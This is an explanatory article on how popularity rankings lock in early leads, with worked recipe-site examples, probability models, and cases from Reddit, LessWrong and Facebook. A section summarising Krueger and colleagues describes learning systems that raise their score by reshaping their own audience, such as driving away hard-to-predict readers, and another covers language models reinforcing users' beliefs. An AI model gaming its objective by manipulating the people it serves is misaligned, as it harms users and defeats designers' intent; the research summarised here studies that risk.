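# Self-reinforcing popularity rankings: how early bursts get locked in, and how to detect and correct it

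## How placement and popularity reinforce each other

A *ranking system* is software that determines which items people see and in what order. The items may be news stories, songs, phone apps or comments under a video, and their order often depends on how many people have already voted for, clicked on, downloaded or played each one. Newspapers printed bestseller lists long before the web existed, but a website can re-sort its list after every vote, so each vote can change the order that the next voters see. An item near the top gets more votes partly because it is near the top, and those votes help to keep it there.

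Suppose a recipe site ranks recipes by number of likes. Someone posts a lentil soup, and six of the cook's friends like it within an hour. The site is quiet, so this lifts the soup from fortieth place to first. Half of all visitors notice the recipe in first place, and one in ten of those who notice the soup like it, so it gains five likes per hundred visitors. A fish stew is in fortieth place, where only a tenth of visitors notice it. One in five of those who notice the stew like it, so it gains two likes per hundred visitors. The better recipe falls three likes further behind with every hundred visitors, even though none of them cheated or showed poor taste.

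The recipe page illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The like count is a *popularity signal*, a count or rate of votes, clicks, downloads or plays that the system uses to sort items. The *objective* is the quantity the system computes and sorts by, or that its builders train it to increase. On the recipe site, it is the number of likes. The *designer's goal* is what the objective should stand for, which here is presumably that visitors find the dishes they would most enjoy. *Exposure* is how often an item appears where people are likely to notice it. A book on the table by the shop door has more exposure than the same book in the basement. The *position effect* is the change in an item's votes or clicks caused only by its position. For the soup, it is four likes per hundred visitors on top of the one it would have collected in fortieth place.

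*Quality* is how often people choose or approve an item when neither its placement nor other people's choices influence them. Here it is one in ten for the soup and one in five for the stew. A false headline that most readers like has high quality in this sense. An *early burst* is a run of votes soon after an item appears, such as the votes from the six friends. Merit, chance or manipulation can cause one, and the vote count looks the same in all three cases. *Lock-in* is a state in which the current order produces the votes that keep it in place, even if a better item ranks lower. *Exploration* means showing items whose quality is uncertain in order to learn about them. If the site's owner put the stew first for an afternoon, it would collect ten likes per hundred visitors, and the owner would learn that it is better than its earlier like count suggested.

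The fivefold gap in attention is realistic. In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) showed paid online participants a list of science stories and asked them to recommend the interesting ones. When each participant saw the stories in a new random order, a story at the top drew about five times the attention of one lower down. When Lerman and Hogg instead sorted the stories by recommendations so far, the order almost stopped changing after about fifty people. They ran that version twice, with separate groups and all counts starting from zero. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, votes in one run did not reliably predict votes in the other.

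Both halves of the cycle also appear on Reddit, a site where members post links and vote on them. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) recorded the top hundred posts on r/popular, Reddit's front-page list, every two minutes for about eleven months and analysed a sample of 10,000. Among posts that reached the top fifty, a doubling of votes in the last ten minutes was associated with 161 per cent higher odds of still being there two minutes later. Posts higher on the page also drew comments faster, and activity fell sharply below rank 80. These are correlations, and an exciting post would climb and gather comments without help from its position. Oddly, a doubled net score was associated with 48 per cent lower odds of staying in the top fifty, which Chan and colleagues suspect reflects some influence they could not observe.

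Random assignment avoids that problem. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen Reddit posts an early up-vote, so these posts were on average no better than the rest. With the top one per cent of scores excluded, the up-voted posts still finished significantly higher, which the researchers attributed largely to the extra visibility from the early vote.

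### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists described this pattern long before web rankings existed. In interviews with Harriet Zuckerman in the early 1960s, Nobel laureates repeatedly remarked that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Merton drew on these interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), which named the effect after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. He also argued that fame increases exposure, which he called visibility. Any one chemist, he noted, read only about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, and a familiar name on a paper made it more likely to be read.

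This feedback is an example of *cumulative advantage*. Merton used the term in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) for processes in which an initial advantage brings further advantages, so that gaps widen until something dampens them. He traced the idea to a passing phrase in his own 1942 paper.

Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) models cumulative advantage statistically, with citations to scientific papers as a leading example. In the model, each urn starts with one red ball and one black. Drawing red counts as a success and adds another red ball, while drawing black ends the turn. Half of the urns fail on the first draw. Of those that succeed, two thirds succeed again, then three quarters of those, and so on. Price's formula predicts that about ten urns in a thousand will reach at least 99 successes, although all thousand started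 out identical. In this model, a lack of success does not lower an item's later chances. In a ranked list it does, because every item that climbs pushes another down.

### Merit, copying and placement

A high vote count can have three different causes, which people who look only at the count tend to confuse. The item may be good, like a song that strangers play twice after hearing it without a title or chart position. People may be copying each other, as when a diner sees two neighbouring restaurants and picks the full one over the empty one. Or placement may have created the popularity, as when the same diner never considers a third restaurant because it is out of sight round the corner.

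Copying popular choices can be reasonable. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) distinguishes people who treat popularity as a rough hint of quality from people who enjoy a film or song more when their friends know it too. Even the second group presumably cares whether the film or song is good, so a ranking that ignores quality still serves them imperfectly.

Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, estimated the size of all three causes. They modelled the chance of a vote as the chance that a participant notices a story in a given position, multiplied by the chance that someone who has noticed it votes for it. They estimated both from randomly ordered lists without vote counts, then showed the counts to other participants and measured how far the votes departed from the prediction. Between the top and bottom quarters, the stories' appeal differed by a factor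 of about three and the attention due to position by a factor of about four. Stories with vote counts in the top quarter got about twice as many votes, relative to the prediction, as those in the bottom quarter. The displayed counts also changed people's judgement of what they had read. Participants recommended 50 per cent of the stories they opened in full when no counts were visible, and 66 per cent when counts were visible. These ratios come from one setting, in which participants, who were paid a small fee, had to scroll through a list of a hundred science stories. A list of five items would surely show a weaker position effect.

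Of the three, designers fully control only placement. They cannot make the soup taste better. Hiding the like counts removes one prompt to copy, but friends will still recommend things to each other elsewhere, and the order of the page still shows users which items are popular. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) makes this point about apps on a social network: users may infer something about an app's usefulness from its rank, so a high-ranked app may keep some advantage even after a correction for unequal attention.

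Influence among users and a platform's own popularity feedback can also combine to outweigh quality. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (2026) simulates channels that compete for an audience, with separate weights for quality and each of these two effects. When quality had enough weight, popularity followed it. With quality weighted at 0.10 and the other two at 0.45 each, channels of different quality ended up with similar spreads of popularity, and in some runs a weaker channel became very popular because of an early lead. Nobody knows the corresponding weights on a real platform, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often.

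### Why designers sort by popularity anyway

Popularity is easier to measure than quality. Votes and clicks accumulate on their own, whereas measuring quality takes random placement, paid reviewers or some other deliberate effort. The counts also usually carry some information about quality, so a ranking can help readers even after its order has locked in. In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, the order froze after about fifty people. Even so, for most later participants, at least 40 per cent of the first twenty places held stories from the most appealing fifth, compared with about 20 per cent if the list had been shuffled.

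A simulation in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2017) suggests when following popularity can raise the average quality of choices. Each simulated choice followed popularity with a fixed probability and quality otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1, choosing by quality alone gave an average quality of about 0.67, while choosing by popularity alone gave 0.5, no better than picking at random. The average was highest when about 40 per cent of choices followed popularity. Choices based on quality moved good items up the ranking, and choices based on popularity then concentrated on them. This optimum held when second place drew half as many popularity-based choices as first place. When it drew only a quarter as many, the ranking settled too early and preserved the random effects of the first few choices.

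Some errors also do not average out as votes accumulate. *The few-get-richer* (2019) describes a systematic one. If only a few news sources cater to a particular group of readers, that group's clicks are concentrated on those sources and move them towards the top, where readers with no preference click on them as well. Similar sources in a more crowded category split their readers' clicks and stay lower. *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks* (2018) notes that under social influence a small difference in quality can lead to a large difference in popularity, so the size of a lead is a poor guide to how much better the leader is, even when the order is right.

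### Formulas and recommenders that learn

Some ranking systems sort by a formula that anyone can read. Lemmy, free software for running discussion sites much like Reddit, publishes its own. In Lemmy's *Ranking Algorithm*, a post's rank value is

Rank = ScaleFactor × log(max(1, 3 + Score)) / (Time + 2)^1.8

where Score is up-votes minus down-votes and Time is the post's age in hours. The documentation gives the reason for the logarithm: "votes tend to snowball". Of two posts of the same age, one with a score of 97 has only twice the rank value of one with a score of 7. Age counts for a great deal more. To keep at six hours the value that a score of 7 gave it at two hours, a post would need a score of about 3,000. With a formula like this, a reader can see exactly where votes enter and work out by hand what another ten would do. Reddit does not disclose the full rule behind r/popular, but there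 too one rule puts the posts in the same order for everybody.

A learned recommender instead sorts each person's items by the predictions of a statistical model, which its builders train on logs of what people clicked, liked and ignored. The For You feed on the social network X is a well-documented case. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the version that X published in 2023. In that version, a model took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past behaviour, and estimated the probabilities that the user would reply, repost, like and so on. The system then added these up with fixed weights. The trade site PPC Land reported that X released a version in January 2026 that leaves the predicting to a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to X, this model uses no hand-made inputs and works from each user's history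 of engagement. The weights remain adjustable, and in August 2026 X published a new set that cut the weight for replies from 13.5 to 5.0.

A ranking model can favor popular items even if nothing in its code mentions popularity. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) explains that when the clicks in the training data concentrate on a few items, the model learns to use popularity as a stand-in for relevance. This leads to a *retraining loop*, which *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes. Exposure shapes what people do, what they do becomes training data, and the new data shapes the next round of exposure. If the recipe site replaced its like count with a model of this kind, the likes that the soup collected while ranked first would enter the training data as evidence that people want soup. The stew's few likes would count against it, and unless the logs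 also recorded each recipe's position, there would be no way to tell from them which visitors saw the stew and skipped it and which never scrolled that far.

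## Comparing what the objective rewards with what the designer wanted

The search for a loop starts with writing down the designer's goal in one sentence and the objective, exactly as the software computes it, in another. The goal should make sense even if the ranking system did not exist, as "visitors find the dishes they would most enjoy" does. "Visitors find popular dishes" is not a suitable goal, because the site could meet it by putting any dish at the top for a month and making it popular.

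The next step is to go through the objective term by term and ask whether each number would be different today if the system had placed the item elsewhere last week. If it would, the term is a *self-reinforcing term*, one that rises because the system acted on it earlier. A small formula shows why such terms need marking:

score = estimated quality + weight × past votes

Suppose the recipe site adopts this formula with a weight of 2. The quality estimate for each dish is the percentage of paid tasters who like it, and these tasters never see the page. The lentil soup gets 10 and the fish stew gets 20. Suppose also that the site now has only these two recipes, and that first and second place draw the same attention as first and fortieth place did before. With its six early likes, the soup starts with 22 points to the stew's 20, so it ranks first. Both dishes then gain likes at the earlier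 rates.

| Visitors so far | Soup's likes | Soup's score | Stew's likes | Stew's score | Quality's share of the soup's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 22 | 0 | 20 | 45% |
| 100 | 11 | 32 | 2 | 24 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 56 | 122 | 20 | 60 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 506 | 1,022 | 200 | 420 | 1% |

The tasters were right, and the formula included their quality estimate. But that estimate has an upper limit, so it stopped mattering as likes, which have no limit, accumulated.

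A smaller weight would have protected the stew from the six friends. With a weight of 0.02, the stew starts on top and gains ten likes per hundred visitors. After 20,000 visitors, its 2,000 likes are worth 40 points, which brings its score to 60. If someone then posts a curry that 40 per cent of tasters like, it enters at the bottom of the page with 40 points. It gains only four likes per hundred visitors, compared with the stew's ten, and falls further behind. Votes do lift the better dish under other conditions, but a small weight alone does not ensure this.

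Real objectives have more terms than this one, and some of the self-reinforcing ones look harmless.

| Term in the objective | Can earlier placement raise it? |
|---|---|
| Count of votes, clicks, downloads or plays | Yes, through exposure |
| Clicks per showing | Yes, because a showing near the top draws more clicks |
| A model's prediction of clicks | Yes, if its training logs come from earlier rankings |
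| The author's follower count | Yes, because exposure wins followers |
| The user's own history | Yes, because users choose from what they see |
| Survey answers from users | Partly, because placement affects who has seen the item |
| Verdicts of tasters who see no ranking | No |
| Age of the item | No |

### Four routes from output back to input

The soup's popularity fed back into its ranking in the most direct way, because the score includes the vote count. Anyone who can read the formula can spot this. A logarithm like the one in Lemmy's formula slows the feedback but doesn't stop it.

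A designer who distrusts raw counts may rank recipes by a rate instead, such as likes per visitor. Position effects distort this too, though less obviously. The soup at the top of the page gets more likes per visitor than the stew at the bottom, so the rate also favours the worse dish. Dividing likes by the number of people who noticed each recipe would give the true rates of 10 per cent for the soup and 20 per cent for the stew, but the site records only who loaded the page.

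In a retraining loop, the popularity signal ends up spread across the model's internal numbers, so there is no line of code to mark. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) located the signal there by feeding a trained recommender artificial histories of either popular or niche items and comparing its internal activity. The difference gave a "popularity direction", and pushing the activity along it made the recommendations more or less popular. The model's only input was the sequence of items each user had chosen, so an inventory of a learned system has to cover where the training data came from as well as the code.

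The remaining route is through the people who make the items. If soup keeps ranking highest, cooks will post soup, and some good stews will never exist. Clementson (2026) makes this argument about social media in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. Clementson argues that posters learn which messages the ranking rewards, which changes the supply for everyone, and offers this as a way to reconcile conflicting experiments. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election did not measurably shift several political attitudes over three months, but a later experiment on X found that its algorithmic feed did shift some opinions. Both experiments looked for changes in viewers. Munger, in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further and argues that the effect of audience feedback on producers is by far the largest.

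Neither piece measures the size of that effect, which is hard to do by experiment. If half the users get a different feed, both halves still choose from the same posts, written by people who have already adapted to the usual ranking. The best evidence so far is what publishers and politicians have told platforms about their own behaviour, and much of it concerns Facebook.

### Clickbait on LessWrong

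*Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* is a developer's account of adding a recommender to the front page of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large archive of essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. The site used an outside service, Recombee, without knowing which algorithms it ran. LessWrong sent Recombee data on whether a reader clicked on a post, scrolled as far as the comments, and voted.

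In early results, readers in a randomly assigned test group clicked 20 to 30 per cent more often than the control group. The developer then looked at the recommendations and found that the gain came from the most clickbait-like posts, with titles such as "If you weren't such an idiot...". The developer described the algorithm as "good at the stated objective but not my actual objective".

Votes were a flawed measure of what readers valued, even though a reader could click on a silly title and then not vote for the post. Votes were rare, and readers voted for the clickbait at least as often as for other posts. They also voted much less on old posts, which does not necessarily mean they valued those posts less.

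The developer changed the rotation setting, which had let the service repeatedly show the same few posts from the top of its list, and added a near-rigid quota for the age of recommended posts: half had to be more than a year old, 30 per cent between 30 days and a year old, and 20 per cent under 30 days old. The developer accepted the resulting drop in clicks.

The quota is crude, but it relies on a post's age, which a high ranking cannot increase. It is less clear how well the quota worked. The developer rated the resulting posts 7 out of 10 for quality, based on personal impression. The developer continued to judge changes by both click rate and reading the recommendations by hand; click rate alone would have made the first version look like a success.

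The objective measures the wrong thing, so clickbait would beat good essays on clicks even if every post had equal exposure. Separately, a feedback loop gave early winners extra chances to collect clicks, because top-ranked posts were shown repeatedly. Correcting for position would address the loop but leave the clickbait in place.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the purpose of its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where users spend most of their time on the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and help people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook already ranked posts by signals such as the number of reactions, comments and shares. It would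 now also predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and place those higher. Posts from friends and family would come before public ones.

The objective became public three years later, when the *Wall Street Journal* obtained internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described the point system Facebook used to measure meaningful social interactions (MSI). A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth thirty. Multipliers then adjusted the score for whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

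The multipliers reflected some of the stated goal, but the points reflected little of it. Four significant comments earned 120 points, more than a hundred likes did, and the scale as reported did not distinguish a comforting comment from an insult. The emoji weights drew the most attention in the press. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 an angry face had counted as much as five likes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that users chose "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts. It also noted that the weight for "angry" was later cut to zero.

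Facebook's own data scientists were more worried about reshares. They singled out a part of the system called *downstream MSI*, which raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. A post could therefore rise because strangers were likely to respond to it later, even though the goal was to encourage conversations with family. Downstream MSI also fails the placement test, because each person who sees the post can start another chain, and the system presumably learned to predict from those reshares.

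According to Hagey and Horwitz, early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health information also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020. An undated internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, confirms that the change covered only civic and health posts. It proposes extending "the existing launch" with a one-month test that would remove the downstream share model for all content in countries at risk of violence. The stated reason was that the classifier for civic posts missed many of them in those countries.

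Anna Stepanov, who led the team, briefed Zuckerberg on a wider removal in April 2020. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore using MSI to decide whether to correct a flaw in MSI. Any change that removes self-reinforced engagement will lower a measure of engagement, so this test tends to block the correction even when it serves the original goal well.

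Facebook later gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) is a dated log of the changes. Facebook expanded tests of this change in August 2021 and applied it worldwide in July 2022. In 2023 it gave more weight to surveys that asked users what they found informative or worth their time. It announced another change of approach in January 2025. Neither this log nor the *Journal*'s report records Facebook removing the downstream term for every kind of post.

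The change probably did some of what Facebook wanted. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. The change also slowed a decline in comments, which had worried the company and was a less publicised reason for making the change. But in repeated surveys during summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

The documents also contain the most specific accounts of creators adapting to a ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them hostile, while posts about animals and self-care struggled. His staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts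 from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative.

These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a party that has become more negative may want to blame an algorithm. Facebook's spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. Still, similar complaints reached the company from Spain, Taiwan and India, and admitting to a more negative campaign makes a party look bad. Theory also gives the complaints some support. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio modelled the feedback between users' behaviour and the visibility of posts, and found that boosting engagement based on sharing amplifies misinformation. An earlier working paper, *Crowding Out the Truth?*, derived a trade-off between a platform's engagement and its users' welfare.

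### Sitting in a loop and learning to exploit it

The recipe site's formula is part of a feedback loop but has no goal, since it only adds up numbers and sorts. Other systems can learn to exploit their loops if their training favours versions that change their own future inputs to their advantage.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own output. For example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction, or by making its audience easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with unusual tastes. They call the incentive to change the audience *present* if doing so would raise the score. The incentive is *revealed* if the training method would lead the system to learn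 the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if it would not.

Their tests are deliberately tiny, so that a system will almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training reveals. In one test, a learner chooses at each step between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating loses half a point immediately and gains a full point on the next step. The learner is told to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should always defect, and ordinary training produced that result.

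Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth and randomly alters the training settings. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were duplicated. The reward and the instruction to ignore the future had not changed. Even without a population of copies to select from, a standard method, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five.

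They repeated the comparison in a toy news service. Showing a user an article always raised that user's interest in the topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them, so some drift was built in. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training produced extra drift only above 60 per cent accuracy, which suggests that testing a weak system may not reveal a problem that a stronger one would have.

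A remedy called *context swapping* moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but failed in the news service.

Product teams do something similar to population-based training by hand when they run several versions of a feed for a month and keep the one with the best figures. Krueger and colleagues did not study such teams, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason to examine how a company chooses between versions, and over what period, as well as the formula, because a version may have the best figures after a month by changing who still visits.

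### Recommenders as an alignment problem

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The LessWrong developer was struck by how closely the project resembled the failures this field warns about. Krueger and colleagues classify the news example as a specification problem, a gap between the measure of performance and what its designers intended.

Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, make the fullest case for treating recommenders as part of AI alignment. They argue that large platforms optimise for things that are easy to measure, such as clicks and time spent, but only weakly related to what users care about. To fix this, recommenders must learn preferences from ordinary language, make good use of scarce human feedback and resist manipulation by determined adversaries, and more general AI will need the same abilities. Because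 recommenders have so many users, researchers could learn quickly which ideas fail.

Vendrov and Nixon raise several objections to their own argument. Success might give people false confidence in methods that break down in more capable systems. A control that reduces anger can also be used to increase it. A partly aligned system might suppress warranted anger, such as anger at a botched response to a hurricane. The objection they consider most serious is that companies may fix their recommenders anyway once doing so is profitable, in which case outside researchers would do more good elsewhere. They also say their estimate that aligned recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the general problem is close to a made-up number. The essay opened with claims about addiction and political radicalisation, but in October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms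 to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

Much of this disagreement is about what researchers should work on. The LessWrong case is strong evidence for a narrower point, that a recommender can optimise for an objective its designer did not intend. It involved no malice or exotic technology, and the developer found the fault by reading the titles. The sceptics so far have the stronger argument about how much that experience would help with a system whose output nobody can check by reading.

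The same structure may exist in language models that learn from the users they influence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model learns users' beliefs, repeats them as if it were an independent authority, and then learns the strengthened versions. *Lock-in* here refers to a population's beliefs, not the order of a list. In the paper's mathematical version, one model and a number of users all estimate the same quantity. If the number of users, multiplied by the model's trust in each user and each user's trust in the model, exceeds one, the group never settles on the truth, because everyone keeps counting the same evidence twice. With a hundred users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. The paper also examines chats from about 167,000 users of a ChatGPT mirror site and finds that the diversity of value-laden concepts in users' messages turned downwards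 when new model versions arrived. Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, this diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5, and in an analysis that followed individual users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. The paper calls its evidence preliminary.

### Why "less popular" is not the goal

Some people mostly want hits, and others want obscure records. Correcting a popularity loop by giving popularity less weight for everybody would therefore replace one poor objective with another.

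Schirmer and colleagues propose comparing the popularity of each user's recommendations with that of the user's own past choices. If 80 per cent of the items in someone's history have fewer than 500 interactions, then 80 per cent of the items recommended to that person should too. They compare these percentages at several popularity thresholds and average the squared differences, so a score of zero means that the recommendations match the user's history at all of those thresholds.

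On this measure, the usual diagnosis was often wrong. The experiments used a standard recommender trained on four datasets: visits to places in Tokyo, two sets of film ratings and one of beer reviews. On the Tokyo data, the popularity of the recommendations already matched that of users' choices well. On the other three, the recommendations were on the whole somewhat less popular than what users had chosen. Methods that cut popularity for everyone generally made the match worse. In one comparison, pushing all users equally towards niche items raised the error by 143 per cent on the Tokyo data and 106 per cent on the smaller film set, though it lowered the error by 10 per cent on the larger one. Adjusting the push to each user's estimated mismatch lowered the error on all four datasets, by between 4 and 16 per cent.

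This is a better measure than average popularity, but a user's history is also on the list of self-reinforcing terms. People chose those films and beers from what a page, shop or friend had shown them. A visitor to the recipe site who has seen soup at the top for a year will have a history full of soup, and a recommender that keeps recommending it will score almost perfectly.

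## Calculating when an early lead becomes permanent

A short calculation can show whether an early lead in a simple list is likely to last. The usual starting point is the *Pólya urn*, a model from probability theory. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Each red draw raises the chance of drawing red again, much as each like raises an item's chance of getting more likes on a page sorted by likes.

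After many draws the share of red balls settles, because one more ball hardly changes an urn that already holds thousands. The share it settles at is random, with every value between 0 and 100 per cent equally likely. One urn may end up 20 per cent red and another 70 per cent, although both started with the same two balls and followed the same rule. The earliest draws matter most. Whichever colour is drawn first has a 75 per cent chance of holding the majority in the long run. If an urn starts with six red balls and one black, red has a 63 in 64 chance of ending up with the majority.

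In a Pólya urn, the chance of adding a colour depends on the size of its lead, but the item in first place on a ranked page gets the same attention whether it is one vote ahead or a thousand. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* therefore analyses urns in which the chance of adding each colour depends only on the current order of the counts. It also covers systems in which several counts grow at once.

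The main theorem's reinforcement assumption is that in any pair of items, at least one gains faster on average than the other whenever it ranks higher. If this is true of only one of the two, that item must also have some chance of pulling ahead from a tie. A list sorted by votes meets this assumption as long as higher places get more attention, because the better item in a pair gains faster when it also ranks higher.

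Under this assumption the order *almost surely* stops changing, which means that the probability of it changing forever is zero. Each time the item with this property takes the lead, it has at least some fixed chance of never losing it again. If that chance is 5 per cent, the probability that the item takes the lead and loses it a hundred times is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. This bound approaches zero as the number of lost leads grows.

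A ranking can become permanent only if, while it holds, each item gains votes faster on average than every item below it. Equal rates are not enough, because a gap that changes only by chance eventually closes. Often several rankings meet this condition. If every item always has some chance of gaining a vote, any of these rankings could become permanent, whatever the starting counts.

### Two recipes

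Suppose a page lists two recipes, A and B, and sorts them by likes. Thirty per cent of the people who notice A like it, compared with 20 per cent for B. Ninety per cent of visitors notice the recipe in the top slot, and 45 per cent notice the one in the second. Likes arrive one at a time, and each recipe gains them at a rate proportional to the share of visitors who notice it multiplied by the share of those people who like it.

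| Current order | A's likes per visit | B's likes per visit | Chance that the next like goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on top | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 | 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 | 75% |
| B on top | 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135 | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 43% |

Both orders pass the test, so either can be final. When B is on top it gains 0.18 likes per visit to A's 0.135, and its lead tends to grow even though A is the better recipe. In general, the worse of two items can stay on top if

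attention to top slot / attention to second slot > quality of better item / quality of worse item

Here the attention ratio is 2 and the quality ratio is 1.5. If 70 per cent of visitors noticed the second slot, the attention ratio would fall to about 1.3. With B on top, A would then gain 0.21 likes per visit and B 0.18, so A would eventually overtake B, however large B's lead. The dividing line is 60 per cent, where A and B would both gain 0.18 likes per visit.

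Catching up can still take a long time. At 70 per cent, A closes the gap by only 0.03 likes per visit, so it needs about 170 visits on average to make up a deficit of five likes, and about 3,300 to make up a hundred.

Now return to the original page, where 45 per cent notice the second slot, and suppose that B is one like ahead. Let x be the probability that A ever draws level. The next like goes to A with probability 3/7, which levels the score at once. Otherwise it goes to B, and A must then make up one like twice over, which happens with probability x². So

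x = 3/7 + (4/7)x²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/4. Because B's lead grows on average, A is not certain to catch up, so the answer is 3/4. Each additional like that A has to make up multiplies the probability by 3/4, so if A is k likes behind, the probability that it ever draws level is 0.75^k. By the same reasoning, if the page has A on top and B is k likes behind, the probability that B ever draws level is only (1/3)^k.

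When the recipes are level, suppose the page shows them to each visitor in random order. Averaged over the two orders, A gains 0.2025 likes per visit and B gains 0.135, so the next like goes to A with probability 0.6. Let w be the probability that B wins for good from a tie. If A takes the lead, B draws level again with probability 1/3 and the race restarts. If B takes the lead, it keeps it forever with probability 1/4, and otherwise the race restarts. Therefore

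w = 0.6 × (1/3) × w + 0.4 × (1/4 + (3/4) × w)

which gives w = 0.2. Without any burst, then, the worse recipe wins in 20 per cent of runs, and identical pages can settle into opposite orders, as they have in experiments with real audiences. If B starts k likes ahead, it loses only if A first draws level and then wins from the tie. B's chance of winning is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.75^k.

| B's early lead in likes | Chance that B wins for good |
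|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 95.5% |
| 20 | 99.7% |

Two friends of A's cook are enough to make A, the worse recipe, more likely to win than B. Five friends would have reduced B's chance to less than one in a thousand.

The page collects 0.36 likes per visit with A on top and 0.315 with B on top, so locking in B reduces likes by 12.5 per cent. B's share of the likes settles at about 57 per cent, so anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that visitors prefer B. Showing the recipes in random order to more than 40 per cent of visitors would undo this lock-in.

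On a longer list, whether an item can rise depends on how it compares with its neighbours rather than with the first item. On the forty-place recipe site, half of visitors notice the top recipe and a tenth notice the last. If attention falls by the same proportion at each step, each place gets only about 4 per cent more attention than the one below it. The fish stew, which is in last place and which one in five people like, can then overtake any neighbour that fewer than about 19 per cent of people like. If the recipes above it are mostly mediocre, the stew can climb the list one place at a time and finally pass the soup. But small steps can also preserve a bad order. If quality rose by just under 2 per cent per place, from 10 per cent at the top to 20 per cent at the bottom, the list could stay in reverse order of merit, because each recipe's advantage in attention would outweigh the higher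 quality of the one below it.

### Why a better success rate is not enough

Ranking items by likes per viewer instead of total likes removes the simplest advantage of exposure, but a good item can still get stuck. The *multi-armed bandit* problem explains why. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds, and each pull may pay out and also reveals something about that machine. Under the *greedy* rule, the gambler always pulls the machine with the best record so far and never tries another just to learn more about it. A site follows the same rule when it gives its only featured spot to the recipe with the most likes per viewer.

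Suppose 30 per cent of people like A and 20 per cent like B, and the site first shows each to ten people. There is about a 15 per cent chance that at most one of the ten will like A. If one person likes A and two like B, the site features B. B's measured rate stays near 20 per cent as more people see it, but A's stays at 10 per cent because nobody sees it any more. Extra traffic improves only B's estimate, so A returns only if B's measured rate happens to drop to 10 per cent.

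A longer initial trial reduces the risk that an early lead becomes permanent, but by less than one might expect. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models a sequence of visitors who each see all earlier results and choose one of two options. Each option has had N trials before the first visitor arrives. If every visitor picks the option with the better average so far, and the true difference in quality is less than roughly 1/√N, the chance that nobody ever picks the better option is at least a constant divided by √N. Making the trial a hundred times longer therefore lowers this guaranteed minimum risk only tenfold.

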